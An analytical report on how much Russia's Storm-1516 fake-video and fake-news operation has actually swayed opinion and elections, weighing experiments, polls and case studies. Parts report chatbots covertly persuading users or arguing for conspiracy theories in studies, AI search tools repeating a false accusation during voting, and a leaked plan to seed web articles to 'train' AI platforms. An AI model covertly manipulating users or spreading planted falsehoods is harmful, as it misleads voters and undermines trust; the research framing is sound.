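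A fact-check shown straight after the video made people believe it even less, but did not repair the politician's reputation. Most of that damage had faded by the last survey, within a week. But some people on X see a new fake about Zelensky every few days, and this experiment can't show whether repeated small losses of reputation add up over months.

The political scientist Emily Thorson calls this kind of lingering effect a "belief echo". According to the review *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, she compared people who had seen a falsehood and its correction with people who had seen neither. The falsehood affected the first group's attitudes even though they recognised it was false.

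A warning before the video doesn't fully prevent the effect either. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, of a fictional local official admitting he had taken a bribe. They then rated whether he was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) through 0 ("impossible to say") to +3 (definitely yes).

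The second experiment had the most complete design. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a version with another man's face swapped in. A control group saw a recording in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. The general warning said only that deepfakes exist, and the specific warning said that this video had been flagged as a deepfake.

| Video | Warning | Is he guilty? | Is it a deepfake? |
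|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real | General | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real | Specific, and untrue | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Confession inaudible | None | −0.29 | 0.00 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as convincing as the real recording. The specific warning reduced the deepfake's effect on the guilt rating by about 63 percent, but people who had read the warning still rated the official clearly more guilty than the control group did. Clark and Lewandowsky found the same influence among participants who said they believed the warning. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so the percentages are rough.

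The set-up probably makes the effect look stronger than it would be for a well-known politician. The official was fictional, so participants knew him only from the video, whereas people who watch a fake about Zelensky usually have an opinion of him already. Some participants may also have assumed that the researchers wanted them to use the video. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations.

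*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) tested a video closer to Storm-1516's usual format, in which a supposed witness accuses a politician. In the first experiment, 1,250 British adults read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a video, made with a commercial AI tool, in which a woman identified a local politician as the driver. Some of these viewers first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was probably false. They rated the politician less guilty than viewers who saw no warning, but guiltier than people who had read only the description of the accident.

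The researchers also varied the woman's accent, expecting British viewers to trust her less if she sounded Indian. The viewers instead found the version with the Indian accent slightly more reliable and less likely to be fake. This may be because people notice flaws in an artificial voice more easily when it imitates an accent they know well. The unsuitable accents in Storm-1516's videos may therefore put off fewer viewers than expected.

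Video may add less to a fake story's influence than people assume. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes about invented political scandals on 443 people, comparing them with the same misinformation as text and as synthetic audio. The deepfakes planted false memories of the scandals and in some cases cut people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after the researchers explained the deception. Everyone in the study received this explanation, which was more thorough than a label on a post, whereas many people who see a fake on X never see a correction from a fact-checker or a Community Note.

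### Do fakes make people trust the news less?

Storm-1516's fakes could plausibly reduce trust in news, since a reader who falls for an imitation of a real newspaper and later learns the truth may become warier of the newspaper itself. But the deepfake experiments didn't test this, because they measured trust in a particular video rather than trust in news.

There is better evidence that warnings about fakes can do this kind of damage. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning made people no better at recognising the deepfake but less willing to rely on the real recording. The guilt rating for the real recording fell from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky also cite earlier studies in which education about deepfakes made people distrust real videos or online news in general.

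Labels on text seem to have narrower effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with a representative sample of British adults, found that people who learned that AI wrote a text about a policy thought the text less accurate and were less interested in the policy. Here too, their support for the policy did not change significantly. Neither did their concern about misinformation online.

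News about foreign interference may damage trust too. Eady and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, giving them a reason to doubt the election. If they are right, the campaign damaged trust among people who never saw its posts but heard a great deal about them.

### How to read a poll about a fake story

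Researchers can measure belief by asking people whether specific false claims are true, as NewsGuard does in surveys with the polling company YouGov. The results include people who heard a story from a friend or a chatbot. But a single poll can't show how many people believe a claim because of Storm-1516.

A poll that asks only about a fake story can overstate the story's influence, because some people who say they believe it will never have heard it and are guessing from their general opinion of its target. To estimate how many, the pollster could also ask about something nobody has ever alleged. Suppose 20 percent of respondents say that Zelensky bought two yachts with stolen aid, and 14 percent say the same about an invented purchase, such as a vineyard in Chile. The yacht story's circulation then accounts for only about 6 of the 20 points.

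Asking people whether they had heard a claim before only partly helps to show whether it persuaded them. If 40 percent of those who had heard the yacht story believe it, compared with 10 percent of those who hadn't, the 30-point gap doesn't measure persuasion, because people who dislike Zelensky are more likely to follow accounts that spread stories about him and would be more willing to believe such a story wherever they heard it.

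Survey results also depend on how the claim is worded. Someone who is sure that "Zelensky bought two yachts for $75 million" has probably come across the fake, because the claim is so specific. But a respondent may agree that "Ukrainian officials steal Western aid" because of real corruption cases. High agreement with this vaguer claim is therefore evidence of Ukraine's reputation and hardly any evidence of Storm-1516's influence.

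Pollsters could come closer to measuring an effect by surveying the same people before and after a fake spreads, though they would need lucky timing. They could also ask about aid to Ukraine. If belief in the yacht story rose but support for aid did not change, the story would have affected views of Zelensky's finances but not of the policy the operators presumably care about.

### Why a conversation persuades more than a post

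The largest persuasion effects in recent research come from conversations with AI chatbots. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

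The eight weeks of covert persuasion barely moved attitudes, by 0.034 standard deviations. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, enough to take someone from the middle of the range to about the 64th percentile. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation was between ten and twenty times as effective, depending on the measure.

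Other experiments confirm that open conversations with AI can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested chatbots against champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across almost 20,000 conversations, the AI moved people's views about 5 points more than the humans did, according to Tadepalli's essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) on the discussion site LessWrong.

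Chatbots can also make people believe false things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). Chatbots told to argue for the theory raised belief in it substantially, and those told to argue against it lowered belief. People who talked to the misleading chatbots trusted AI more afterwards, but a later correction reversed the false belief. The debunking conversations greatly improved what participants wrote in mock social media posts, while the misleading ones had little effect, so someone may come to believe a story without helping to spread it.

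None of these figures applies directly to a fake video in a feed, and the 21-point figure would greatly overstate the effect of a typical view. Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. People in the open conversation also spent some time on one subject because the study asked them to, whereas most people who scroll past a Storm-1516 post give it a second or two.

The 1-point figure isn't a suitable substitute for Storm-1516's effect per view, which could be larger or smaller and could differ for each of the four outcomes. The covert chatbot argued about economics, and only when the policy came up naturally, which may have been rare. Storm-1516's videos make shocking accusations against people, and the deepfake experiments suggest that opinions of a person are easier to change than views on policy. On X, a user may also see dozens of accounts repeat the same accusation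 and conclude that it must be at least partly true, an impression that one chatbot can't create.

A post is more like a written message than a conversation with a chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared the two formats on British political issues. Conversations with one model were 41 percent (2.9 points on a 100-point scale) more persuasive than a written message, and those with another were 52 percent (3.6 points) more persuasive. These figures imply that the written messages moved people by about 7 points. A month after the conversations with the first model, between 36 and 42 percent of their effect remained.

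Tadepalli argues that persuasion of the kind measured in studies has not shown up in the real world. This is a fair objection to predicting election results from experiments, but small effects are very hard to detect outside a laboratory. Suppose a fake shifts the views of people who take it in by 7 points, and one in 20 people who have it on their screen takes it in. The average effect among everyone who had it on their screen is then 0.35 points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 80,000 people who had the post on their screen and 80,000 similar people who did not for an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. The study by Eady and colleagues had 1,496 participants in total.

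## Can an effect on elections or on support for Ukraine be estimated?

An effect can be estimated only very roughly, because nobody has measured how many people Storm-1516's stories reached in any country or how strongly the stories affected them. Any estimate of votes or opinions changed therefore depends on assumptions. A rough calculation can still indicate what size of effect is plausible and why polls and election results would not reveal it.

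### Exposure multiplied by effect

The best model for such a calculation comes from research on vaccines. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, wanted to know how far stories shared on Facebook had put Americans off the Covid-19 vaccine. They multiplied the number of people who saw each story by the story's average effect on one person, then added up the results:

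Total impact = Σ (people who saw story i × effect of story i on one person)

Allen and colleagues had good data on both exposure and persuasion. Facebook had given researchers figures on how often its American users saw widely shared links. To measure persuasion, the team ran experiments with a total of 18,725 people, testing how vaccine stories changed participants' intention to get the vaccine. They could not test every story this way, so they had ordinary people rate stories and used machine learning to predict the effects of 13,206 links. The best predictor of a negative effect was how strongly a story implied that vaccines endanger health, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*.

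Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per person than unflagged ones, but few people saw them. Allen and colleagues estimated that unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the flagged ones. One accurate Chicago Tribune article, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, reached more than 50 million Facebook users. It had over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined, according to a news article from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical stories.

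If support for Ukraine works in a similar way, true stories about Ukrainian corruption, which reach far larger audiences through newspapers and broadcasters, may have weakened it more than Storm-1516's fakes have. Storm-1516 invents its stories, but Marc-Antoine Brillant, the head of VIGINUM, told French members of parliament in a closed hearing in April 2026 that only about 20 percent of foreign operations invent anything and the rest exploit true material (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 68*, 2026).

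Outsiders lack both parts of the calculation for Storm-1516. X does not share its exposure figures, and the experiment with DC Weekly's articles included no questions about votes or aid. Researchers could fill this second gap fairly cheaply by showing the videos to randomly chosen participants and explaining the deception afterwards. But in the vaccine study, differences in exposure almost entirely determined which stories had the most impact, so X's figures are probably more important.

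It is also harder to predict votes from opinions about Ukraine than to predict vaccinations from intentions, since someone who intends to get a vaccine needs only to make an appointment. Someone who thinks less of Zelensky after a video about yachts may still vote for a candidate who supports Ukraine, because most voters care more about prices, taxes or immigration.

### How many people might one post persuade?

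The March 2026 post about Zelensky and Epstein got 2.9 million views and, in the middle case, reached 232,000 people in one target country. If it lowered support for aid to Ukraine among them by half a percentage point, about 1,160 people would have changed their view. The assumed drop is half the shift that eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot produced, so it may be too high for a post that most people scrolled past.

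The next table varies both the effect and the number of people reached.

| Effect on those reached | 14,500 people (low) | 232,000 people (middle) | 1.2 million people (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 15 | 232 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 points | 73 | 1,160 | 6,000 |
| 1 point | 145 | 2,320 | 12,000 |

The highest result is about 800 times the lowest, and no public evidence rules out either. Both are net figures, after subtracting people who came to support aid because the post annoyed them.

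Most of the effect may also disappear before anyone votes. Researchers found that roughly 40 percent of the effect of conversations with a chatbot remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the middle estimate would fall from 1,160 people to 464. The damage that deepfakes did to politicians' reputations faded faster, mostly within a week.

### Many stories, the same audience

Adding up many stories is harder because their audiences overlap. The 34 claims about France and Germany that NewsGuard identified drew 274 million views on X over 14 months. Under the same middle assumptions, applied to each story separately, people in France and Germany encountered these stories 21.9 million times. At half a percentage point per encounter, multiplying without adjusting for overlap gives about 110,000 people persuaded.

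Now suppose that everyone in this audience saw ten of the stories. The 21.9 million encounters then come from only 2.19 million people. If the first story has an effect and the other nine add nothing, about 11,000 people change their view. If each story has its own 0.5 percent chance of persuading someone, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

and about 107,000 people change their view, almost as many as without any overlap. The overlap therefore matters enormously if people get used to the fakes, and hardly at all if each new one works as well as the first.

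France and Germany together have about 110 million eligible voters, so these results amount to 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the electorate. That would be a small effect, but it could matter in a very close election. The estimate depends on the half-point effect, which is only an assumption.

### Why polls cannot detect it

A shift of 0.1 percentage points is far too small for a poll to find. To compare two groups of people, such as those who saw a fake and those who did not, a pollster needs this many people in each:

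People per group = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who hold the opinion, and d is the difference the pollster wants to detect. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For an opinion held by about half the population, the numbers are as follows.

| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
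|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

The same formula applies to two separate polls taken before and after a fake story appears. With 1,000 people in each, the pollster could reliably detect only a change of more than six percentage points. Research on persuasion has found nothing like a single post moving a whole country that far.

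Polling only people who saw the fake would not solve the problem, because there are too few of them. If 232,000 people in France had seen the March post, an ordinary national poll of 1,000 would include about three of them. To detect a half-point effect, a pollster would have to find and interview 157,000 of them, two thirds of the post's audience. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points would require a group 17 times the size of the whole audience.

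Interviewing the same people twice reduces the sample needed, because their first answers largely predict their second. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two answers, the pollster would need about 745,000 people per group instead of 3.9 million. Even then, the difference between the groups would be smaller than polling errors from other sources, such as some voters refusing to answer. A poll that finds no change after a fake story can therefore rule out little more than a very large shift in opinion.

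### What Germany, Hungary and Armenia can't tell us

The effect of a fake on an election is the difference between the actual result and what the result would have been without the fake. Nobody can observe the second result, so the actual result alone doesn't show the effect, although commentators often judge the fakes by it.

In Germany, the far-right AfD doubled its share of the vote from 10.4 percent in 2021 to 20.8 percent in February 2025. Storm-1516 had attacked the party's opponents, including Robert Habeck of the Greens, but the timing makes it unlikely that the operation caused much of the rise. The AfD was already at about 20 percent in national polls in the summer of 2023, before Storm-1516 had published its first story. The fake stories may have affected a few voters at the end of the campaign, but the collapse of the governing coalition, several deadly attacks and a bitter dispute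 over immigration also affected voters.

Timing also helps in assessing the effect on support for Ukraine. In the United States, the share of Republicans who thought their country was giving Ukraine too much aid rose from under a tenth in the spring of 2022 to more than two fifths by June 2023. Storm-1516 appeared two months later, so it did not cause that rise, though it may have helped sustain the opinion afterwards.

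Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's election of April 2026 despite several dozen fakes, many of them aimed at his opponents. His defeat does not show that the fakes had no effect on the vote. He would still have lost if they had won him 20,000 votes. They might also have lost him votes by making his campaign look like a Russian project. A few dozen foreign videos were a minor source of information for Hungarian voters compared with their years of experience with Orbán's government and the media friendly to it.

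Counting wins and losses across many elections would not help much either, because the operators choose where to intervene. They have most reason to do so where a politician they favour is in trouble. If they released most of their fakes in such countries, the fakes would be correlated with defeats even if every one had gained votes for the politician they favoured.

The result of Armenia's June 2026 election would be poor evidence of the stories' effect whichever party had won, because nearly all the posts that DFRLab sampled were in English. The Facebook advertisements probably reached more Armenian voters, but there is no published figure for how many. Armenians also had to weigh the loss of Nagorno-Karabakh, relations with Russia and a possible peace with Azerbaijan, all of which mattered to them before the fake stories about their prime minister appeared.

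Estimates of how many votes Russia has shifted often cover much more than fake stories. At the April hearing, Bruno Fuchs, who chairs the foreign affairs committee of the French lower house, said that Russian influence in Moldova had reportedly affected 300,000 to 350,000 votes out of 1.5 million. He was referring to vote-buying and pressure as well as disinformation, and did not say how the figure was calculated. Paying for a vote influences it much more directly than a video on X does, so the figure can't be used to judge what Storm-1516 can do.

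### The American midterms

A well-documented recent case comes from the November 2026 midterm elections. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a new X account with few followers posted fake videos about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. In one, a supposed former student falsely accused him of sexual abuse.

NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that 15 accounts shared the story immediately, and that about 12 hours later three large accounts that had spread earlier Storm-1516 stories posted one of the videos. Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, flagged all 15 of the first accounts as bots. The video drew roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports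 this as "more than 850,000 people", but a view count doesn't measure how many people watched. *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, by the newsletter writer Shalev (2026), gives a later figure of more than 1.3 million views.

Another video targeted Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. Linvill thinks both videos are probably Storm-1516's work because the accounts that shared them had shared its earlier material, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, concluded that AI had probably generated the Talarico video and called the one about Brown "fairly low-tech".

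The likely effect in Texas was small. If a quarter of the video's viewers lived there and the other middle assumptions hold, 857,000 views correspond to 85,700 Texans. An effect of half a percentage point would have changed about 430 minds, or about 650 if the video had 1.3 million views. More than eight million Texans voted in the previous midterms, in 2022.

Cobler (2026) reported in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* that Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat Texans have elected to the Senate since 1988. The result can't show whether the fakes "worked", although Shalev's headline said election night would. Talarico might have won by a few hundred more votes without them. Or they might have helped him, since his campaign used them to argue that powerful people were slandering him because they could not beat him with the truth. Voters had also seen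 far more advertising than fakes, since this was, according to Cobler, the country's most expensive Senate race.

Some people who study these operations do not expect them to change opinions. Lisa Kaplan, the founder of Alethea, told NPR that the last posts before an election are meant to stir up anger or fear and so affect turnout. Linvill said it was "hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", but possible to reinforce what people already believe. If they are right, a survey that looks for voters who switched sides would miss the main effect. Researchers would need to know whether people who saw the Talarico video were more likely to vote. Public voting records could help them find out if X disclosed who those people were.

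American intelligence agencies have not published an estimate of the effect. A classified assessment shared with Congress in October 2026 described Russian efforts to harm the Democratic Party and undermine voters' confidence, according to Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two senior Democrats who had seen it. They said it found no country trying to hack election systems or tamper with votes, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*. Himes and Warner are not neutral, though they also told NPR that Russia opposes candidates of either party who have backed Ukraine. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had publicly identified Russian fakes in earlier elections but did not respond to the Associated Press, whose article MPR News carried. By the day before the election, Shalev had found no statement from CISA, the FBI or the director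 of national intelligence naming Russia.

The agencies' review of the 2024 election found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered, according to sources quoted by Matishak (2026) in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*. It also found that Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns, with Russia's the most significant. American officials usually reserve "interference" for attacks on the voting process itself, such as changing vote counts, so the finding doesn't rule out that the fake video about Tim Walz changed some votes. In their public report on the 2016 election, the agencies said they had not assessed whether Russia affected the result.

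### VIGINUM's verdict on the French municipal elections

VIGINUM detected four foreign operations during the campaign for France's municipal elections of 15 and 22 March 2026. Storm-1516 ran one of them, cloning the campaign website of Pierre-Yves Bournazel, a candidate for mayor of Paris, to misrepresent his programme. Matryoshka ran another, imitating news media as it usually does. The other two were new to VIGINUM. One used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 websites, and the other, which VIGINUM traced to Israel, attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise.

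VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told Pédech (2026, *Ingérences numériques étrangères*) that all four operations had relatively limited visibility and failed to spread beyond their own accounts and sites. VIGINUM judged that they could not distort the information voters received. Dhiver partly credited the authorities, who had passed technical details to the platforms and publicly exposed the operations during the campaign.

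VIGINUM did not measure whether anyone changed their vote. Nicolas Roche, head of the government secretariat that VIGINUM belongs to, told the April hearing that the secretariat could not judge this either technically or legally. In France, a court decides after an election whether something distorted the result. VIGINUM therefore uses an indicator called the Vigiscore to assess how visible an operation was and whether it spread across several platforms.

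When few people have seen a fake, its visibility is a reasonable substitute for a measured effect, because it can't directly persuade more people than it reaches. If 5,000 voters in Paris had seen the false programme, a half-point effect would have changed 25 minds, and the most it could have directly changed is 5,000. Visibility is much less informative when many people have seen a fake, because the effect could be small or large depending on how persuasive the fake was.

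The reason for the low visibility is less clear. The countermeasures may have worked, or the story about Bournazel's programme may have been too dull to spread. VIGINUM took part in the countermeasures, so it is not an independent judge of their success. Storm-1516's stories are also unlikely to spread widely during local elections, because many of its posts are in English and a dispute over the mayor of Paris interests few people abroad. Roche expected a "much more massive" threat to France's 2027 elections.

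Some French politicians think officials exaggerate the problem. Sylvie Josserand, a member of parliament for the far-right National Rally, quoted a VIGINUM report from September 2025 at the hearing. According to the passage she read out, people in France spend only 0.16 percent of their media time on false information. That is about 29 seconds a day for someone who uses media for five hours. She asked how European countermeasures could be proportionate if nobody had shown that disinformation changes votes.

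Her figure is a good reason to doubt claims of a large effect on the average voter. But it covers false information of every kind, and an average can hide a small group that sees a great deal of it, as a few Twitter users did in 2016. A small effect would be undetectable even if it existed, so Josserand can't use the lack of evidence to show that there is no effect, nor can governments use it to show that there is one.

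### Natural experiments and the strikes on Yandex

Researchers could avoid some of these problems with a natural experiment, an event that changes what people see for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If an operation suddenly went silent, they could compare opinions before and during the silence. In October 2026, many people believed this had just happened.

Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X soon claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian accounts posing as supporters of Donald Trump, the AfD and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most popular posts together had 6.3 million views, more than twice as many as the March post about Zelensky and Epstein. DiResta (2026) reports in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that Zelensky was among those who promoted the theory, and that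 many users offered only their impression that social media had become more pleasant.

The evidence they shared most often was a real chart from the internet company Cloudflare. It showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 percent of its recent peak. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by Graphika, a company that maps online communities, explains that most of this traffic comes from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. Such programs are also called bots, but they have nothing to do with fake accounts on X. *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (Holnburger, 2026) adds that even Cloudflare could hardly count fake accounts, because their operators make them imitate people.

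Graphika then checked whether the political communities had gone quiet. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. Sunday totals had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent over the previous 11 weeks. None of the communities in the viral posts lost their active accounts or their heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities. The monitoring company LetsData also found that Russia-linked networks had kept their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*).

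These checks refute the claim of a mass silence, but they do not show how many accounts in these communities are Russian. If Russians ran 2 percent of the accounts and all of those had stopped posting, the total number of posts might still have stayed well within its normal range. Graphika also did not test Storm-1516 specifically. The operation would not have gone silent if it depended on paid influencers outside Russia and servers that do not belong to Yandex.

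Even when an operation goes silent, its influence may remain unknown. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, a network of fake accounts posting about British politics disappeared for 16 days, according to the detection company Cyabra, cited in The Forward's *When Iran's internet went down during its war with Israel*. The gap is good evidence that someone in Iran ran the accounts. To learn whether the accounts had influenced anyone, researchers would have needed to find a change in British opinion during those 16 days and separate it from the effects of news about the war.

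Researchers studying the 2016 American election compared daily betting odds on the candidates with the timing of Russian holidays, when the Internet Research Agency's employees posted less. Using holidays is a clever way to find differences in exposure, but the odds reflect what gamblers expect rather than how people vote.

For Storm-1516, X's week-long suspension of Johnny Midnight came closer to a usable test. With complete data from X, a researcher could compare the reach of stories released that week with the reach of those released before and after. This would show how much the account adds to the audience, but not what the audience believes. The operators might also have shifted their stories to other accounts during the suspension. Website takedowns have a similar weakness. The domain company Njalla shut down DC Weekly's address, according to gnidaproject, but the operators had hundreds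 of other sites to use.

### Harm that estimates of votes miss

Even an average effect of 0.02 percent can decide something important if the margin is small enough. In the German election of 2025, the BSW, a party that opposed sending weapons to Ukraine, missed the threshold for entering parliament by about 9,500 votes in the official result. If it had got in, the coalition that took office under Friedrich Merz would not have had a majority. The estimate for the 34 claims about France and Germany is 11,000 to 107,000 people, which is large enough to matter when the margin is that small. This is not evidence that the fakes changed the BSW's vote count, and polls could not have shown whether they did.

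A court can also annul an election because of a foreign operation, as Romania's constitutional court did with the 2024 presidential election. Judges can find an election unfair without knowing how many votes the operation changed, so voters can lose the result even if the operation didn't persuade them. Roche said the French government's main concern was avoiding a repeat of the Romanian case.

Repetition could make the effect larger than any single experiment suggests. Suppose each fake story about Zelensky lowers support for him by half a point among people who see all of them, and 40 percent of that effect remains after a month. At eight new stories a month, roughly Storm-1516's rate since the spring of 2025, the total loss would level off at about 4.6 points. If each story's effect instead disappeared after a week, only the latest two would count and the total could not exceed one point.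 Either could be true, though people who see every story probably disliked Zelensky already and so have less support to lose.

A fake can do damage without changing public opinion if politicians repeat it. The yacht story came up in a debate over tens of billions of dollars in aid, which Congress did not approve until April 2024, after Ukrainian troops had been short of ammunition for months. If the story lengthened that delay by even a few days, it did more harm than it could have done by changing a few thousand votes. The evidence that it lengthened the delay is weak. All 49 Republican senators voted against taking up the package on 6 December 2023, and the party's main demand was stricter border policy, so Vance would probably have voted the same way without the yacht story. But the delay was so harmful that even a small chance the story prolonged it would be serious.

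Wrong answers from chatbots can do particular harm while people are voting. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation when NewsGuard asked about it almost 24 hours after the Talarico video appeared. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. Early voting was already under way, so a Texan could have got a wrong answer and voted the same day.

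The clearest harm is to the people whose names and faces the operators use, because it doesn't depend on how many voters are persuaded. The fake about Brown used the name and photograph of Haya Akbik, who had interned for him several years earlier, and attributed an invented allegation to her. She told the Associated Press that it was "completely made up". X removed the original posts, but reporters still found copies a week before the election, some shared hundreds of times. A future employer who searches for Akbik's name may find one long after the election.

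## How do the operators judge success, and who gains from large figures?

Leaked documents show that the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow contractor, counts views, press reports and web pages, and apparently uses the totals to impress its clients in the Kremlin. SDA is best known for Doppelganger, a different operation from Storm-1516. Much less is known about how Storm-1516's own sponsors judge its work.

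### What the operation is for

Anne-Sophie Dhiver, VIGINUM's deputy head, told Pédech in June 2026 that Storm-1516 and Matryoshka aim to get people to talk about their stories rather than believe them. In her view, this talk unsettles public debate and makes it harder to tell true from false. By that standard, a story that nobody believes can succeed if ministers and newspapers respond to it.

The opposing view is that the operators want to cut Western support for Ukraine. In 2025, VIGINUM judged that Storm-1516's main aim was to discredit the Ukrainian government, probably to stop Western aid. The choice of stories supports this view. Of the 77 claims VIGINUM studied, 14 alleged that Zelensky and those close to him had stolen aid money to live in luxury, with purchases such as a casino in Cyprus, Sting's villa in Tuscany and a car that had belonged to Hitler. The operators kept returning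 to an accusation that gives American and German taxpayers a reason to object to aid, although almost any scandal would have served if they had only wanted attention.

Dhiver's description fits Matryoshka, which seeks out fact-checkers, better than it fits Storm-1516. But attention can also help cut aid to Ukraine. Zelensky had to spend time in Washington answering the yacht story, whether or not his listeners believed it.

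Dhiver's account, that the operators want to be talked about, is hard to disprove because almost any coverage would count as a success, even a debunking. If the aim is to cut aid, researchers can look for changes in votes and budgets, though they may find none. Her account also seems to conflict with her view that publicly exposing the operations helped to contain them during the French municipal elections. Both could be true, because a short official bulletin gives the operators much less attention than a front-page story.

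Some of the intended audience may be Russian. Nearly all of Storm-1516's stories also circulate in Russian on Telegram and the blogging platform Dzen within days of first appearing, and VIGINUM thinks this serves propaganda at home. A story that fails to convince Germans could still help persuade Russians that Ukraine's president is a thief.

### What the Social Design Agency counted

For Doppelganger, the SDA and another contractor have cloned news sites such as Der Spiegel and the Washington Post since 2022. Each clone carries one planted article, while its other links lead to the real newspaper. According to Babel, the SDA also had some part in Storm-1516's campaigns. Its documents are therefore relevant to both operations, but they don't show what Storm-1516's own managers count.

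The most detailed paper is the agency's report on the fake story about a flat in the Burj Khalifa for Zelensky's mother. It is dated 9 June 2025, five days after the video went online. *A Leaked Kremlin Report Reveals How They Fabricated Zelensky Dubai Apartment Story* provides a full translation, and the shares below are based on it.

| What the agency counted | Views | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
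| Posts abroad by 19 "contractors" | 10,178,900 | 11.8% |
| "Organic" distribution abroad | 35,971,000 | 41.7% |
| 415 items in Russian media and blogs | 39,664,400 | 46.0% |
| 22 refutations | 410,800 | 0.5% |
| Total | 86,225,100 | 100% |

Nearly half of the 86 million views were therefore in Russia's own media and blogs, where they could do nothing to reduce Western aid. The agency also reported that material in English had 21.4 million views, material in French about 6 million and material in German 148,300. A German official who saw only the total would get a very misleading idea of the fake's German audience.

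The "organic" figure is the agency's main evidence of breakout, since it implies 3.5 views elsewhere for each view of a contractor's post. Outsiders can't check it, because the agency named none of the 19 contractors. An influencer paid by someone else in the network might appear in either row. RFE/RL could not verify the total, but it found two X posts with about 2 million and 1.5 million views, so the story certainly drew millions.

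The agency also counted the refutations in its "total reach", and gave separate slides to the denial by Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation and to comments from outraged social media users. The agency reported no measure of how many people believed the story or changed their minds about aid, and five days would have been very early to measure this.

Bloomberg's reporters found more targets in 73 leaked files from May 2023 to April 2026. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) compares the operation to a Western consulting firm, with performance targets, case studies and systems for tracking opinion. A planning paper for Germany recorded 200,000 new web pages. It set monthly targets of 100 edited articles, aimed at search engines, and six AI platforms to "train" with them. For Armenia, the agency proposed a copy of Wikipedia with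 false information about a leading politician, and said the site could have 5,000 visitors a day within three months. That proposal dates from 14 April 2026, less than eight weeks before the Armenian election, so the three months would have ended after the vote.

Most of the files carry no SDA logo, but European officials and researchers considered them genuine. Baker and Bengani also used internet address records to confirm that 42 websites in the leaked screenshots had existed. This is good evidence that the agency built the sites, but it doesn't show that anyone read them.

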